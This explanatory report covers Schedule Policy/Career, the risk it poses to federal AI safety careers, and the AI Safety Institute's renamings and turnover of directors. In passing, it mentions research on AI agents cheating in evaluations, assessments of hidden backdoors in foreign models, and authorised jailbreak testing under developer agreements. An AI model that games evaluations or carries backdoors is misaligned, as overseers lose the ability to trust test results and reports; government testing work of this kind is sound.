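# Politicization risk for AI safety careers in the US federal civil service

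## What protection did federal employees have, and what does Schedule Policy/Career take away?

The US federal government had roughly 2.3 million employees when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. About 4,000 were political appointees, whom an administration chooses and who normally leave with it. The rest were career employees, whom agencies hire on merit and who normally stay when a new president takes office. The scientists and policy staff who test AI systems and write technical standards for the government usually hold career jobs.

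In June 2026 President Trump placed about 8,000 career jobs in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies can dismiss people in these jobs at will, meaning without the procedures that protect other career employees. The change has increased concern about politicization, in which loyalty or political convenience, rather than merit or evidence, decides who holds a career job or what that person may find and publish.

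### Why career employees had protection

Most federal jobs fall into one of two classes. Agencies fill jobs in the competitive service under standard competitive hiring rules. The excepted service holds jobs that don't suit those rules, grouped in lettered or named schedules. Top managers have a separate class, the Senior Executive Service. According to the Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a group that supports whistleblowers, career staff in Schedules A, B and D are hired differently from competitive employees but earn the same protection against dismissal. Schedule C is different because it holds political appointees.

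The protections began as a response to patronage. By the 1880s, government jobs went mostly to supporters of the party in power. The Pendleton Act of 1883 reserved about a tenth of federal jobs for people who passed competitive exams, and it barred officials from dismissing them for refusing to do political work. In 1912 Congress required agencies to have cause for a dismissal, give their reasons in writing and let the employee respond. Veterans gained a right of appeal outside their own agency in the 1940s. After the Nixon administration tried to draw career staff into election work, Congress combined these protections in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Senate committee behind the act wanted to make dismissal easier for agencies, "but for the right reasons". In 1990 Congress extended the act's appeal rights to most excepted employees.

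### How a dismissal works with and without the protections

Suppose a manager at the Commerce Department wants to dismiss an analyst who has finished the probationary period, the first year or two in a federal job, when an employee has few rights. Under chapter 75 of Title 5, the part of federal law that covers government employment, the case runs like this:

1. The agency gives the analyst written notice, normally at least 30 days ahead, with its specific reasons.
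2. The analyst has at least seven days to reply, in person and in writing, and may bring a lawyer.
3. An official decides and explains the decision in writing. The agency needs a cause that serves "the efficiency of the service", which in practice usually means misconduct or poor work.
4. The analyst can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent tribunal that can reverse the dismissal. Whoever loses there can go on to a federal appeals court.

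Chapter 43 offers agencies a separate route for poor performance, with notice and appeal rights of its own.

If the same analyst's job is moved into Schedule Policy/Career, none of the four steps applies. *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) final rule that governs the schedule, exempts these jobs from chapter 75 and from the chapter 43 procedures. OPM, which writes the government's personnel rules, has published a sample termination notice for agencies and drafted a form on which employees whose jobs move acknowledge that they cannot appeal to the MSPB.

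Ordinary lawsuits probably will not make up for the lost protection. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees excluded from the 1978 act's appeal system cannot challenge their dismissal in district court instead. One commenter on the rule objected that *Fausto* covered only claims under statutes, and OPM answered that it had never read the case more broadly. A dismissed employee may therefore still be able to bring a constitutional claim in court, though few people will want to rely on that when planning a career.

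The rule is less harsh on pay. Employees who move into the schedule keep student loan repayments and retention incentives under their existing agreements, and OPM did not change the severance regulations. The general severance statute covers employees who lose their jobs involuntarily, unless the agency removes them for misconduct, delinquency or inefficiency. The reason an agency records may therefore determine whether a departing employee gets severance, even where no outside body will check whether that reason is true.

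### Where a whistleblower now complains

For people whose job is to find and report problems with AI systems, the change in whistleblower protection may matter as much as the loss of the MSPB appeal, which has drawn most of the attention.

Federal law lists "prohibited personnel practices", which include punishing an employee for political affiliation or for disclosing illegality, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. An ordinary career employee punished in this way can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which is separate from the employing agency. The office can investigate, ask the MSPB to order a remedy, and seek discipline for the official responsible. If the office drops a whistleblower's case, the whistleblower can take it to the MSPB without the office's help, and from there to court.

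The section of law that creates this system excludes the type of position that Schedule Policy/Career claims to cover. President Trump instead ordered each agency to write its own rules against the same practices. The Department of Commerce's *Schedule Policy/Career Prohibited Personnel Practices*, a personnel bulletin dated 3 June 2026, is one example. It is relevant here because Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing body.

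The bulletin's list of 14 banned practices is thorough and follows the statute's wording closely. Managers may not discriminate by political affiliation where any law or regulation forbids it, retaliate for disclosures to Congress or an inspector general, or punish someone for refusing an order that would break the law. The weakness is that the department enforces these bans itself. Complaints go to its Office of the General Counsel within 30 days of the event or of the date when the employee should have known about it. That office decides whether to investigate and, if it does, must use an "unbiased Department official". The Deputy General Counsel for Administration, or a delegate, then rules, normally within 90 days. Nobody reviews the ruling unless the same deputy chooses to reopen it.

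The General Counsel is a presidential appointee whose office ordinarily advises and defends the department. An analyst who believed that a political superior had suppressed a finding about an AI model would be seeking a remedy from the department's own lawyers. Those lawyers might well act fairly, but the older system did not require the employee to rely on that.

Complaints of discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and similar grounds still have a separate channel, and employees must contact a counselor within 45 days to use it. An employee who files a discrimination complaint can't use the bulletin's process for the same subject, and one who has received a final decision under the bulletin can't pursue a discrimination complaint. A union contract may also allow a grievance, but the Congressional Research Service's legal briefing for lawmakers, *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), warns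 that this option may be lost if the agency excludes the position from the bargaining unit.

### From Schedule F to the 2026 rule

President Trump first created this category by executive order in October 2020, near the end of his first term, under the name Schedule F. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, before the schedule had taken hold. OPM then tried to make the schedule harder to revive with a rule issued in April 2024. The rule defined the key statutory phrase as covering only political appointees, let employees keep the protections they had already earned if an agency moved them against their will, and let them appeal to the MSPB if an agency claimed they had lost those protections.

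President Trump restored the 2020 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. The 2024 rule was still in force, so OPM had to replace it. In spring 2025 OPM published a proposed rule, which removed nobody's protections, and opened it for comment for 45 days. It received 40,500 comments, about 94 percent opposed and 5 percent in favor. People comment when they are motivated to write, so these figures reflect the strength of opponents' feelings more than public opinion. OPM published the final rule on 6 February 2026. Later that month the MSPB deleted the matching appeal right from its own regulations, and OPM's rule took effect on 9 March.

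The final rule did not itself move any jobs, because it leaves the President, not OPM, to decide which positions enter the schedule. On 3 June 2026 he issued an order covering 8,000 employees and gave agencies a week to reclassify them (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). OPM had estimated in the rule that the schedule would eventually cover about 50,000 positions, some 2 percent of the workforce, with about 45,000 of them filled. The first batch is around a sixth of the expected total of positions.

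### Four adjectives and what they cover

Schedule Policy/Career depends on the meaning of one phrase in the 1978 act. Congress withheld the dismissal and whistleblower protections from excepted positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The President can remove those protections from career jobs by declaring that they have this character, but only if the phrase covers more than political appointees.

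The Government Accountability Project and its co-plaintiff argue for the narrow reading of the phrase, mostly from history. President Eisenhower used similar words in 1953 when he set up Schedule C to separate political jobs from career ones. The Senate report on the 1978 act tied the phrase to positions then in Schedule C or its equivalent for higher grades. The MSPB has called it a "shorthand way of describing positions to be filled by 'political appointees'", and several later statutes use the same phrase to define "political appointee". The complaint alleges that, apart from the brief episode of 2020, no administration between 1978 and 2025 applied the phrase to a career job.

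OPM replies that the phrase is not a term of art for political appointees, and that each adjective describes a kind of work that other employees also do. The text gives this reading some support, because the words describe the character of a position rather than how its holder was appointed, and Congress could have written "political appointees." The act also lets the President make the determination for positions he has excepted from the competitive service. Still, the plaintiffs seem to have the stronger historical argument, and OPM has to explain why presidents overlooked so large a power for nearly half a century.

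It is also unclear where the broad reading would stop. Lawfare's *The Return of Schedule F* lists the signs of a policy job in the 2020 order. Some are unsurprising, such as substantive participation in developing policy or wide discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. Others are much broader, such as supervising attorneys or "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations and other unpublished policy proposals. Taken literally, the quoted wording would cover a computer scientist whom the White House asked to check the technical claims in a draft AI order. The 2026 rule does not define that wording, so in practice the President sets the limit by signing the list of positions.

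### Accountability against independence

OPM's case starts from democratic control. Voters choose a president, who must delegate hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions to career staff. If those staff resist and their superiors cannot readily remove them, the election changes less than voters intended. OPM says the schedule will let agencies act quickly against people in important jobs who perform badly, commit misconduct or intentionally subvert presidential directives.

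It also makes a historical argument. The reformers of 1883 based hiring on merit but deliberately left dismissal at will, reasoning that a president gains little by firing opponents if he cannot give their jobs to supporters. For about six decades, merit-hired employees had no right to appeal a dismissal. On this view, Schedule Policy/Career restores the original arrangement for a small set of influential jobs. Positions moved from the competitive service are still filled through competitive hiring, and the ban on political discrimination remains as an agency rule.

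The evidence that federal employees are too hard to dismiss comes largely from surveys of those employees. In his 2020 order, President Trump cited a 2016 MSPB survey in which fewer than a quarter of federal employees thought their agency dealt effectively with poor performers. That poor result matters, but it measures opinions about management across the government. It does not show that appeal rights cause the problem, or that the problem is worse in policy jobs, which are the only ones the schedule covers.

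Critics argue that the schedule's likely use differs from its stated aim. The Government Accountability Project's complaint quotes J.D. Vance, before he became vice president, advising Trump to fire "every civil servant in the administrative state" and "replace them with our people". It also quotes a White House fact sheet, issued with the June order, that presents the order as part of a promise to "dismantle the deep state". Opponents selected these quotations for a lawsuit, and the quotations do not prove that any particular dismissal will be political, but they make it hard to treat the schedule as a neutral fix for slow procedures.

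A separate change by OPM also casts doubt on the claim that merit still governs hiring, which the 1883 bargain depends on. OPM added an essay question to federal job applications that asked candidates to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union, sued with two others. On 11 September 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts found that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it for nearly all grades. OPM replaced the question and told agencies to ignore the old answers.

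At-will status may affect even employees who keep their jobs, because they know that an unwelcome memo could get them dismissed without a hearing. The plaintiffs say that OPM failed to properly address commenters' evidence of the protections' benefits. Fear of dismissal could equally push a weak performer to do better, and neither the plaintiffs' quotations nor OPM's survey evidence shows how much it would change what a government scientist writes.

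### The lawsuits

Three lawsuits challenge the schedule directly. AFGE and another union filed a fourth but dropped it in November 2025 to join the case in Maryland (Karira, Price and Martire 2025, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*).

| Lead plaintiff | Court | First filed | Latest main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Treasury Employees Union | District of Columbia | 20 January 2025 | Government moved to dismiss, 7 October 2026 |
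| Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility | Maryland | 28 January 2025 | Request to amend the complaint, 4 March 2026, still undecided in October |
| Government Accountability Project, with a federal retirees' association | District of Columbia | 6 February 2025 | Government's final brief for dismissal, 6 November 2026 |

All three lawsuits were on hold for long stretches while the courts waited for OPM's rule and, in two of them, also for the President's list. As of the last docket entries, in October and November, no judge in these cases had paused the schedule or ruled on whether it is lawful (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*; *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*; *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*). In the Maryland case, Public Employees for Environmental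 Responsibility (2026) names four union bodies, including AFGE and the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, as fellow plaintiffs in its proposed new complaint.

The plaintiffs' main claim is statutory. They argue that the 1978 act protects career employees and that the President cannot remove that protection by reclassifying their jobs. They also make a due process claim. Courts have treated a job as a kind of property if the government can remove the employee only for cause, and the government may not take that property without notice and a hearing. OPM stated in the rule that it would give existing employees no individual hearing when their jobs moved to the new schedule. The plaintiffs can point to *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), in which an appeals court required dismissal procedures even when an agency took someone out of the competitive service by reclassifying the job. OPM answers that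 the court was interpreting a statute that Congress replaced in 1978. The Congressional Research Service's lawyers think the property argument becomes less clear if the schedule survives the statutory challenge, so the cases will most likely depend on how courts read the four adjectives.

A third legal challenge relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts strike down agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. The government designed the policy to defend against this challenge by having the President, not OPM, move jobs into Schedule Policy/Career, since courts have held that the President is not an "agency" under the act. The rule itself can still be challenged because OPM issued it.

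In 2025 the government argued in Maryland that the case was premature because the policy had harmed nobody yet and might never do so. That argument is harder to make now that thousands of jobs have moved into the schedule. The government's 2026 motions in Washington still contest the courts' jurisdiction. In October the Government Accountability Project's side filed declarations from seven "impacted" members who want to stay anonymous, and the government opposed the request for pseudonyms.

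Career officials could also lose protection through a separate set of cases. The administration has dismissed some of them by invoking the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution directly, without using the schedule. Wagner (2026, *Judge*) reported in October that US District Judge Jesse Furman had found such firings unlawful and warned that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". In June, the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews MSPB decisions, had agreed to hear a case on the same theory (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). None of these rulings decides whether Schedule Policy/Career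 is lawful. But if the government wins on Article II, at least some officials outside the schedule could lose their protection too, and a ruling against the schedule would help them less.

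## Which federal AI jobs has the change reached, and what else can end one?

President Trump named the first jobs in Schedule Policy/Career in Executive Order 14410 of 3 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). Very few of the positions in its long appendix obviously involve testing or researching AI systems. The order covers more of the people who work on chip exports, budgets and technology policy. Agencies can also end a federal AI job in ways unrelated to the schedule.

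### How the order identifies a job

Almost every entry in the appendix gives an agency, a job title and the number of a position description, the document that sets out a job's duties. Several employees can share one description. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), law professor Nick Bednar counted over 4,800 positions in the appendix, shared by about 8,000 affected employees. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said 97 percent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the government's main pay scale. Most of the lower-graded positions are in the White House budget office.

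Having the same title as a listed job does not put someone in the schedule. The Justice Department alone employs more than 10,000 attorneys, more people than the order covers across the whole government. To check, an employee has to find their agency and office in the appendix, then match both the title and the number. Gilbert Employment Law's *How to Determine If You Are Now In Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that both appear on the SF-50, the form on which agencies record changes to a person's job. Affected employees should also have received a new SF-50 recording the conversion, effective 3 June, as Kupor (2026) instructed agencies in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*.

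This check does not work for some jobs at the National Institutes of Health. The appendix also covers branch chiefs and division directors there who influence decisions over at least $20 million in research funding and help set funding priorities, but it gives no numbers for them.

Renumbering a listed job or moving it to another office does not take it out of the schedule, which matters for an AI testing body that has already changed its name twice. Adding a job to the schedule requires a new presidential action, according to Gilbert Employment Law. But employees can also enter the schedule through promotion. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reported that OPM's guidance allows agencies to promote current staff into listed positions. Because so few of these positions are below GS-15, most junior AI specialists would probably first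 come under the schedule this way.

The order also changed some terms of these jobs. OPM's rule had not changed the severance regulations, but the President amended them in June. An employee in the schedule now gets no severance if the agency's written notice gives poor performance or misconduct as the reason for dismissal. Agencies must also set aside a separate bonus pool for these employees. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the union AFGE objects to combining bonuses with at-will status, because staff who carry out the administration's aims could earn rewards while anyone the administration considers insubordinate could lose their job at once.

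### AI work in the appendix

The table covers offices where someone might do AI safety or AI policy work. The figures are counts of entries in the appendix, except the one for the Office of Management and Budget, which is Bednar's count of positions.

| Office | Entries | Kinds of job |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 4 | Policy advisors, two of them supervisors |
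| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | 29 | 12 export policy analysts, 7 advisors, 5 supervisory trade analysts, 5 others |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Pentagon) | 1 | Special projects lead |
| Office of Management and Budget (White House) | 137 | Policy analysts, program examiners, economists, IT specialists and others |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (White House) | 0 | None |
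| Science and Technology Directorate (Homeland Security) | 8 | 6 program managers, a deputy chief of staff, a supervisory program analyst |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | About 50 | Mostly managers, budget staff and personnel staff |
| Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (State) | 4 | Supervisory foreign affairs officers |
| Bureau of Emerging Threats (State) | 1 | Supervisory foreign affairs officer |
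| Office of Science (Energy) | 2 | A program manager and a financial supervisor |
| National Science Foundation | 6 | 4 grants staff, a senior advisor, a biological science administrator |

The NIST entries matter most for AI safety because NIST houses the testing body. All four are for policy advisors, not research scientists or engineers. The appendix lists NIST as a single unit, so it doesn't show whether any of the four advisors works at the testing body. On this evidence, the people who design and run tests of AI models have not lost protection through the schedule, but someone who turns the results into advice for senior officials might have.

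The Bureau of Industry and Security is much more exposed. It runs the controls on exports of advanced chips, and its entries include most of the titles you would expect for that work, such as export policy analysts at three levels of seniority, advisors and a "Director of Technology". One position number appears under three titles, so there are slightly fewer than 29 separate descriptions. A senior analyst in one of these jobs who advises against a chip sale that the White House wants now does so without the right to a hearing before dismissal. The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration has five entries, two of them for export control analysts.

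The appendix lists 137 positions at the Office of Management and Budget, which had a workforce of 518 and which oversees agencies' spending and issues rules for their own use of AI. Several people can hold the same position, so the share of its staff affected could be higher than those figures suggest. The Department of Agriculture had 81 positions listed in a workforce of over 74,000. The only other White House office in the appendix is the one for drug policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President on science, is not listed, but its jobs serve the President so directly that they have little protection from politics.

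Few entries mention AI. Outside the Pentagon's AI office, only three listed officials have the term in their titles: one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one at the Defense Logistics Agency and one in the Pentagon's school system. Judging by their titles, they manage data and AI for their own agencies and do not assess the risks of advanced models. Titles are an imperfect guide, though, because a "program manager" at Homeland Security's science directorate could be running an AI project or one on airport scanners.

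NIST's scientists also can't assume technical work is exempt in principle. The military departments and the Pentagon's research office together have seven entries for computer scientists, and the research office has three for general engineers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has 16 for health scientists and 22 for their supervisors. Bednar found it unclear what policymaking, if any, the agency's scientific staff inform. If the administration can classify an epidemiologist as policy-influencing, it could try the same argument for a scientist who writes AI testing standards.

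### Will the list grow?

OPM had estimated 50,000 positions. But FEDagent reports that an unnamed official told the news site MeriTalk the President wanted to focus on the most senior policy officials, and that there were no plans to move more job titles "at this time".

Bednar thinks the administration kept its first list small so that it would be easier to defend in court. The lawsuits against the schedule depend on whether its jobs really have a policy-making character, which is easier to argue for supervisors than for junior staff. If the government wins with this list, it can later add jobs with a weaker connection to policy. He therefore treats the titles already in the appendix as a guide to which other jobs might be at risk.

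Bednar's own analysis gives a reason to doubt this account. Many of the listed jobs concern procurement, personnel and internal budgets, and he considers the list "much more focused on internal agency operations" than on the policy work that the law describes. An administration choosing jobs purely to impress judges would probably have left many of those out. Still, the list seems more likely than not to grow. The official's assurance covers only the present, OPM published its much larger estimate four months before the order, and the order directs agency heads to petition for any further positions they find that qualify. Any addition would at least be public, because the President has to make it.

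### Routes that need no reclassification

A NIST scientist whose job is not on the list can still lose it in several ways, some of which take less effort than a dismissal under the old rules.

**Probation.** The probationary period, when employees have few rights, normally lasts one year in the competitive service, and the equivalent trial period in the excepted service can last two. An executive order of April 2025 also reversed the default at the end of that time: the job now ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest. A manager can therefore end a new hire's job by doing nothing. This matters for AI work because an agency that is building up a new technical team will have many recent hires. (Employees appointed to Schedule Policy/Career jobs have no trial period, under the June order, but this gains them little when the agency can dismiss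 them at will throughout.)

**Expiry of a term.** A term appointment has an end date that the agency sets at hiring, usually one to four years away. Letting the term run out doesn't count as a dismissal, so the agency needs no cause and the employee can't appeal it as a dismissal. An agency can therefore lose someone whose findings are unwelcome without giving a reason, and this is hard to detect from outside because most terms end for ordinary reasons. An employee on a term may have much less job security than a permanent colleague who runs the same tests in the same office. The job notice should give the type of appointment, and the SF-50 confirms it after hiring.

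**Layoffs.** In a reduction in force, the government's term for a layoff, an agency abolishes positions because of a lack of work, a shortage of money or a reorganization, and it does not have to accuse anyone of poor performance. Federal law requires it to consider type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings in deciding who stays. These rules make it harder to single out one analyst, but they offer little protection when the agency closes a whole office, and they tend to favor long-serving staff over recent recruits. McKenzie reports that OPM says agencies cannot use Schedule Policy/Career for mass layoffs. However, OPM's June guidance includes a separate template for layoff policies covering employees in the schedule.

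When their budgets are cut, agencies leave vacancies open, let term appointments expire and eventually lay people off. Congress or the administration can shrink an AI program this way without judging any individual's work, and an employee who suspects a political motive would have difficulty proving it.

### Dismissals under Article II

The government bases the dismissals that bypass the schedule on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President. It argues that this power overrides Congress's limits on removing some career officials.

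The most important ruling against this theory so far concerns Maurene Comey, a career federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years. On 16 July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing Article II "and the laws of the United States". Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, records that her supervisors had consistently given her the highest praise. She alleges that the department dismissed her because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and an opponent of President Trump, or because of her own perceived politics. The government relied first on a statute that makes federal prosecutors "subject to removal by the Attorney General", and then on the Constitution.

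Judge Furman rejected both arguments on 26 October 2026. He ruled that the Attorney General cannot fire these prosecutors without cause and that Article II does not change that, according to Bednar's *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?* (2026). He also reinstated Comey, ABC News reported in *Judge reinstates Maurene Comey after ruling her firing unlawful* (2026). The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

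Comey's case took more than 15 months to reach that point. The reasoning may help others, though. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, argues that this ruling and a second one, in *Comans*, matter for other career staff who received similar termination letters. Chuzi represents fired federal employees and so has a stake in that reading. Other judges do not have to follow a single district court's ruling.

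*Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, which is before the full Federal Circuit, could settle more. The MSPB had ruled that the two immigration judges in the case were "inferior officers" whom the President could remove at will, as Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reported. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* said in August that the court would consider the case in the fall, and the hearing was still to come in mid-September, according to Candela (2026), *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*. Candela, who called it perhaps the most important case for federal employees since 1883, writes for Justice Connection, which has filed briefs on the employees' side. Still, the case has unusual reach. The MSPB must follow the Federal Circuit's decisions, so a government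 victory would affect other employees' appeals too.

The effect of such a victory on AI staff would depend on who counts as an inferior officer. The Constitution distinguishes officers, who exercise significant government authority, from ordinary employees. Immigration judges decide whether people may stay in the country, but a scientist who measures whether a model can help write malware has no comparable authority. The argument would therefore probably apply better to the head of a testing program than to its technical staff. A broader theory of presidential power could remove the distinction between officers and employees.

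The MSPB has also become less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. A day later it declined to hear the case of a former MSPB member whose firing a lower court had upheld, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. A NIST scientist outside the schedule can still appeal a dismissal to the MSPB, but the President can fire the board's members.

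### How much each route has mattered so far

Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. McKenzie takes this estimate from a report by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, and attributes the losses to efforts to shrink the civil service. That is almost 15 times the number of jobs in the first batch placed in Schedule Policy/Career. None of those employees lost their jobs under the schedule, because OPM's rule took effect after that period and the President didn't list any positions until more than three months after it ended.

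The comparison is rough. The 8,000 people in the schedule have lost protection, not necessarily their jobs, while the 118,000 have left. McKenzie gives no breakdown by dismissal, layoff, resignation or retirement, and the period begins about four months before President Trump returned to office. The total also doesn't show how many of those who left worked on AI. It does show that the government could lose science staff on a very large scale while the old protections were in force. For a scientist or engineer who tests AI models, the length of the appointment, the time left on probation and the agency's budget are probably greater risks at present than Schedule Policy/Career, though the schedule may well be the greater risk for a senior export policy analyst at Commerce.

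## What happened to the AI Safety Institute after 2024?

The Biden administration founded one federal body specifically to test AI for safety, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, and the Trump administration inherited it. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

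The AI Safety Institute's history is the closest thing to a test of how politics affects federal AI safety work. Every new administration changes agency priorities, and career staff expect that. They have more to fear if officials remove people because of where they used to work, or decide which test results the public may see. All three seem to have happened at the institute, although nobody has reported that any of them required Schedule Policy/Career.

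### The institute under Biden, and the first cuts

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Its stated mission was to advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It relied on cooperation from leading developers, who volunteered to share details of their models and to follow the government's guidelines on testing and transparency, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

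The institute's staff first faced a threat to their jobs under President Trump in February 2025, when news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires with few protections against dismissal. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. In early March NIST dismissed about 70 people across the agency, far fewer than reports had suggested. It is unclear how many of them worked at the institute, or how many of its staff left by choice. The planned cuts covered recent hires throughout NIST, so they are weak evidence that anyone was singling out safety testing.

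### What changed in the mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June 2025. In a statement that Mitchell quotes, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now begins its list of duties with the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI". The table compares that list with the institute's aims under Biden.

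| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI and CAISSI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and use of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Replaced |
| Tests of new models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators | Kept |
| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Individual rights dropped |
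| Guidance | Safety guidelines | Security guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, with a new emphasis |
| Rival countries' models | No separate duty | Assess their capabilities, their spread, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure US dominance of standards | Redirected |

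The core of the work remains for someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is less to rely on for those concerned about AI systems escaping human control, because the list doesn't name that risk and the word "demonstrable" favors dangers that testers can already show. In practice, the center's researchers have still published some closely related work on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

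The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. That is uncomfortable for a scientific agency, but the White House gave the instruction openly, and it concerned a guidance document, not the result of a test. The change of mission as a whole looks like a sharp but ordinary change of policy, since an elected administration announced it and the technical work largely survived.

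The second renaming appears to have changed only the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST revised its overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, and news reports were calling the center CAISSI by 12 October. The timing strongly suggests that the order led to the new name. Some other agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, although the President has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

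### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday 20 April 2026. He was no longer in the job by that Thursday, and there are two accounts of why.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that the White House had pushed Burns out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. One source said some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

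The Commerce Department told Mitchell, who writes for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had actually started and on who made the decision. Commerce gave no reason for the decision. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, publicly concluded that Anthropic was the cause, though he seems to have inferred this rather than been told it.

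A more innocent explanation is that the center tests Anthropic's models, and officials could reasonably hesitate to put a recent Anthropic employee in charge while the company was fighting the government in court. But Commerce must have known Burns's last employer when it chose him, and agencies normally handle such conflicts by having officials sell their shares and stay out of certain decisions. Ball wrote that Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. The government also hadn't shunned Anthropic entirely. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the company's newest model at the time.

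Burns probably lost the job because of a past association, and no account faults his work. This is only one case, and any White House watches a director more closely than it watches engineers. It is still a discouraging precedent for AI safety specialists, because many of them have worked at one of a handful of companies.

Fall had a more conventional background. According to MeriTalk, he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. On 20 July, three months after his appointment, Commerce confirmed that he had resigned. An official told the news site Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head.

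Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Commerce gave no further details about Fall's departure. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later relied on press reports in asking Commerce to justify what he described as the White House's ousting of both directors. The claim that Fall's post was always temporary is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, which called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Even so, the evidence of a political removal is much weaker for Fall than for Burns. Raman was still acting head as of 8 November, well past the few weeks Commerce had predicted.

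### The testing went on

Technical work continued despite the turmoil in leadership. Less than two weeks after Burns's removal, the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

NIST (2026) described what such agreements allow in a March presentation to its outside advisers. The center's staff get access to models before and after release. Companies waive their terms of service so that staff can "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards), and the center shares its results with the companies in confidence. The center also had research agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and RAND, and it chaired a task force on AI and national security that included the NSA and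 the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War.

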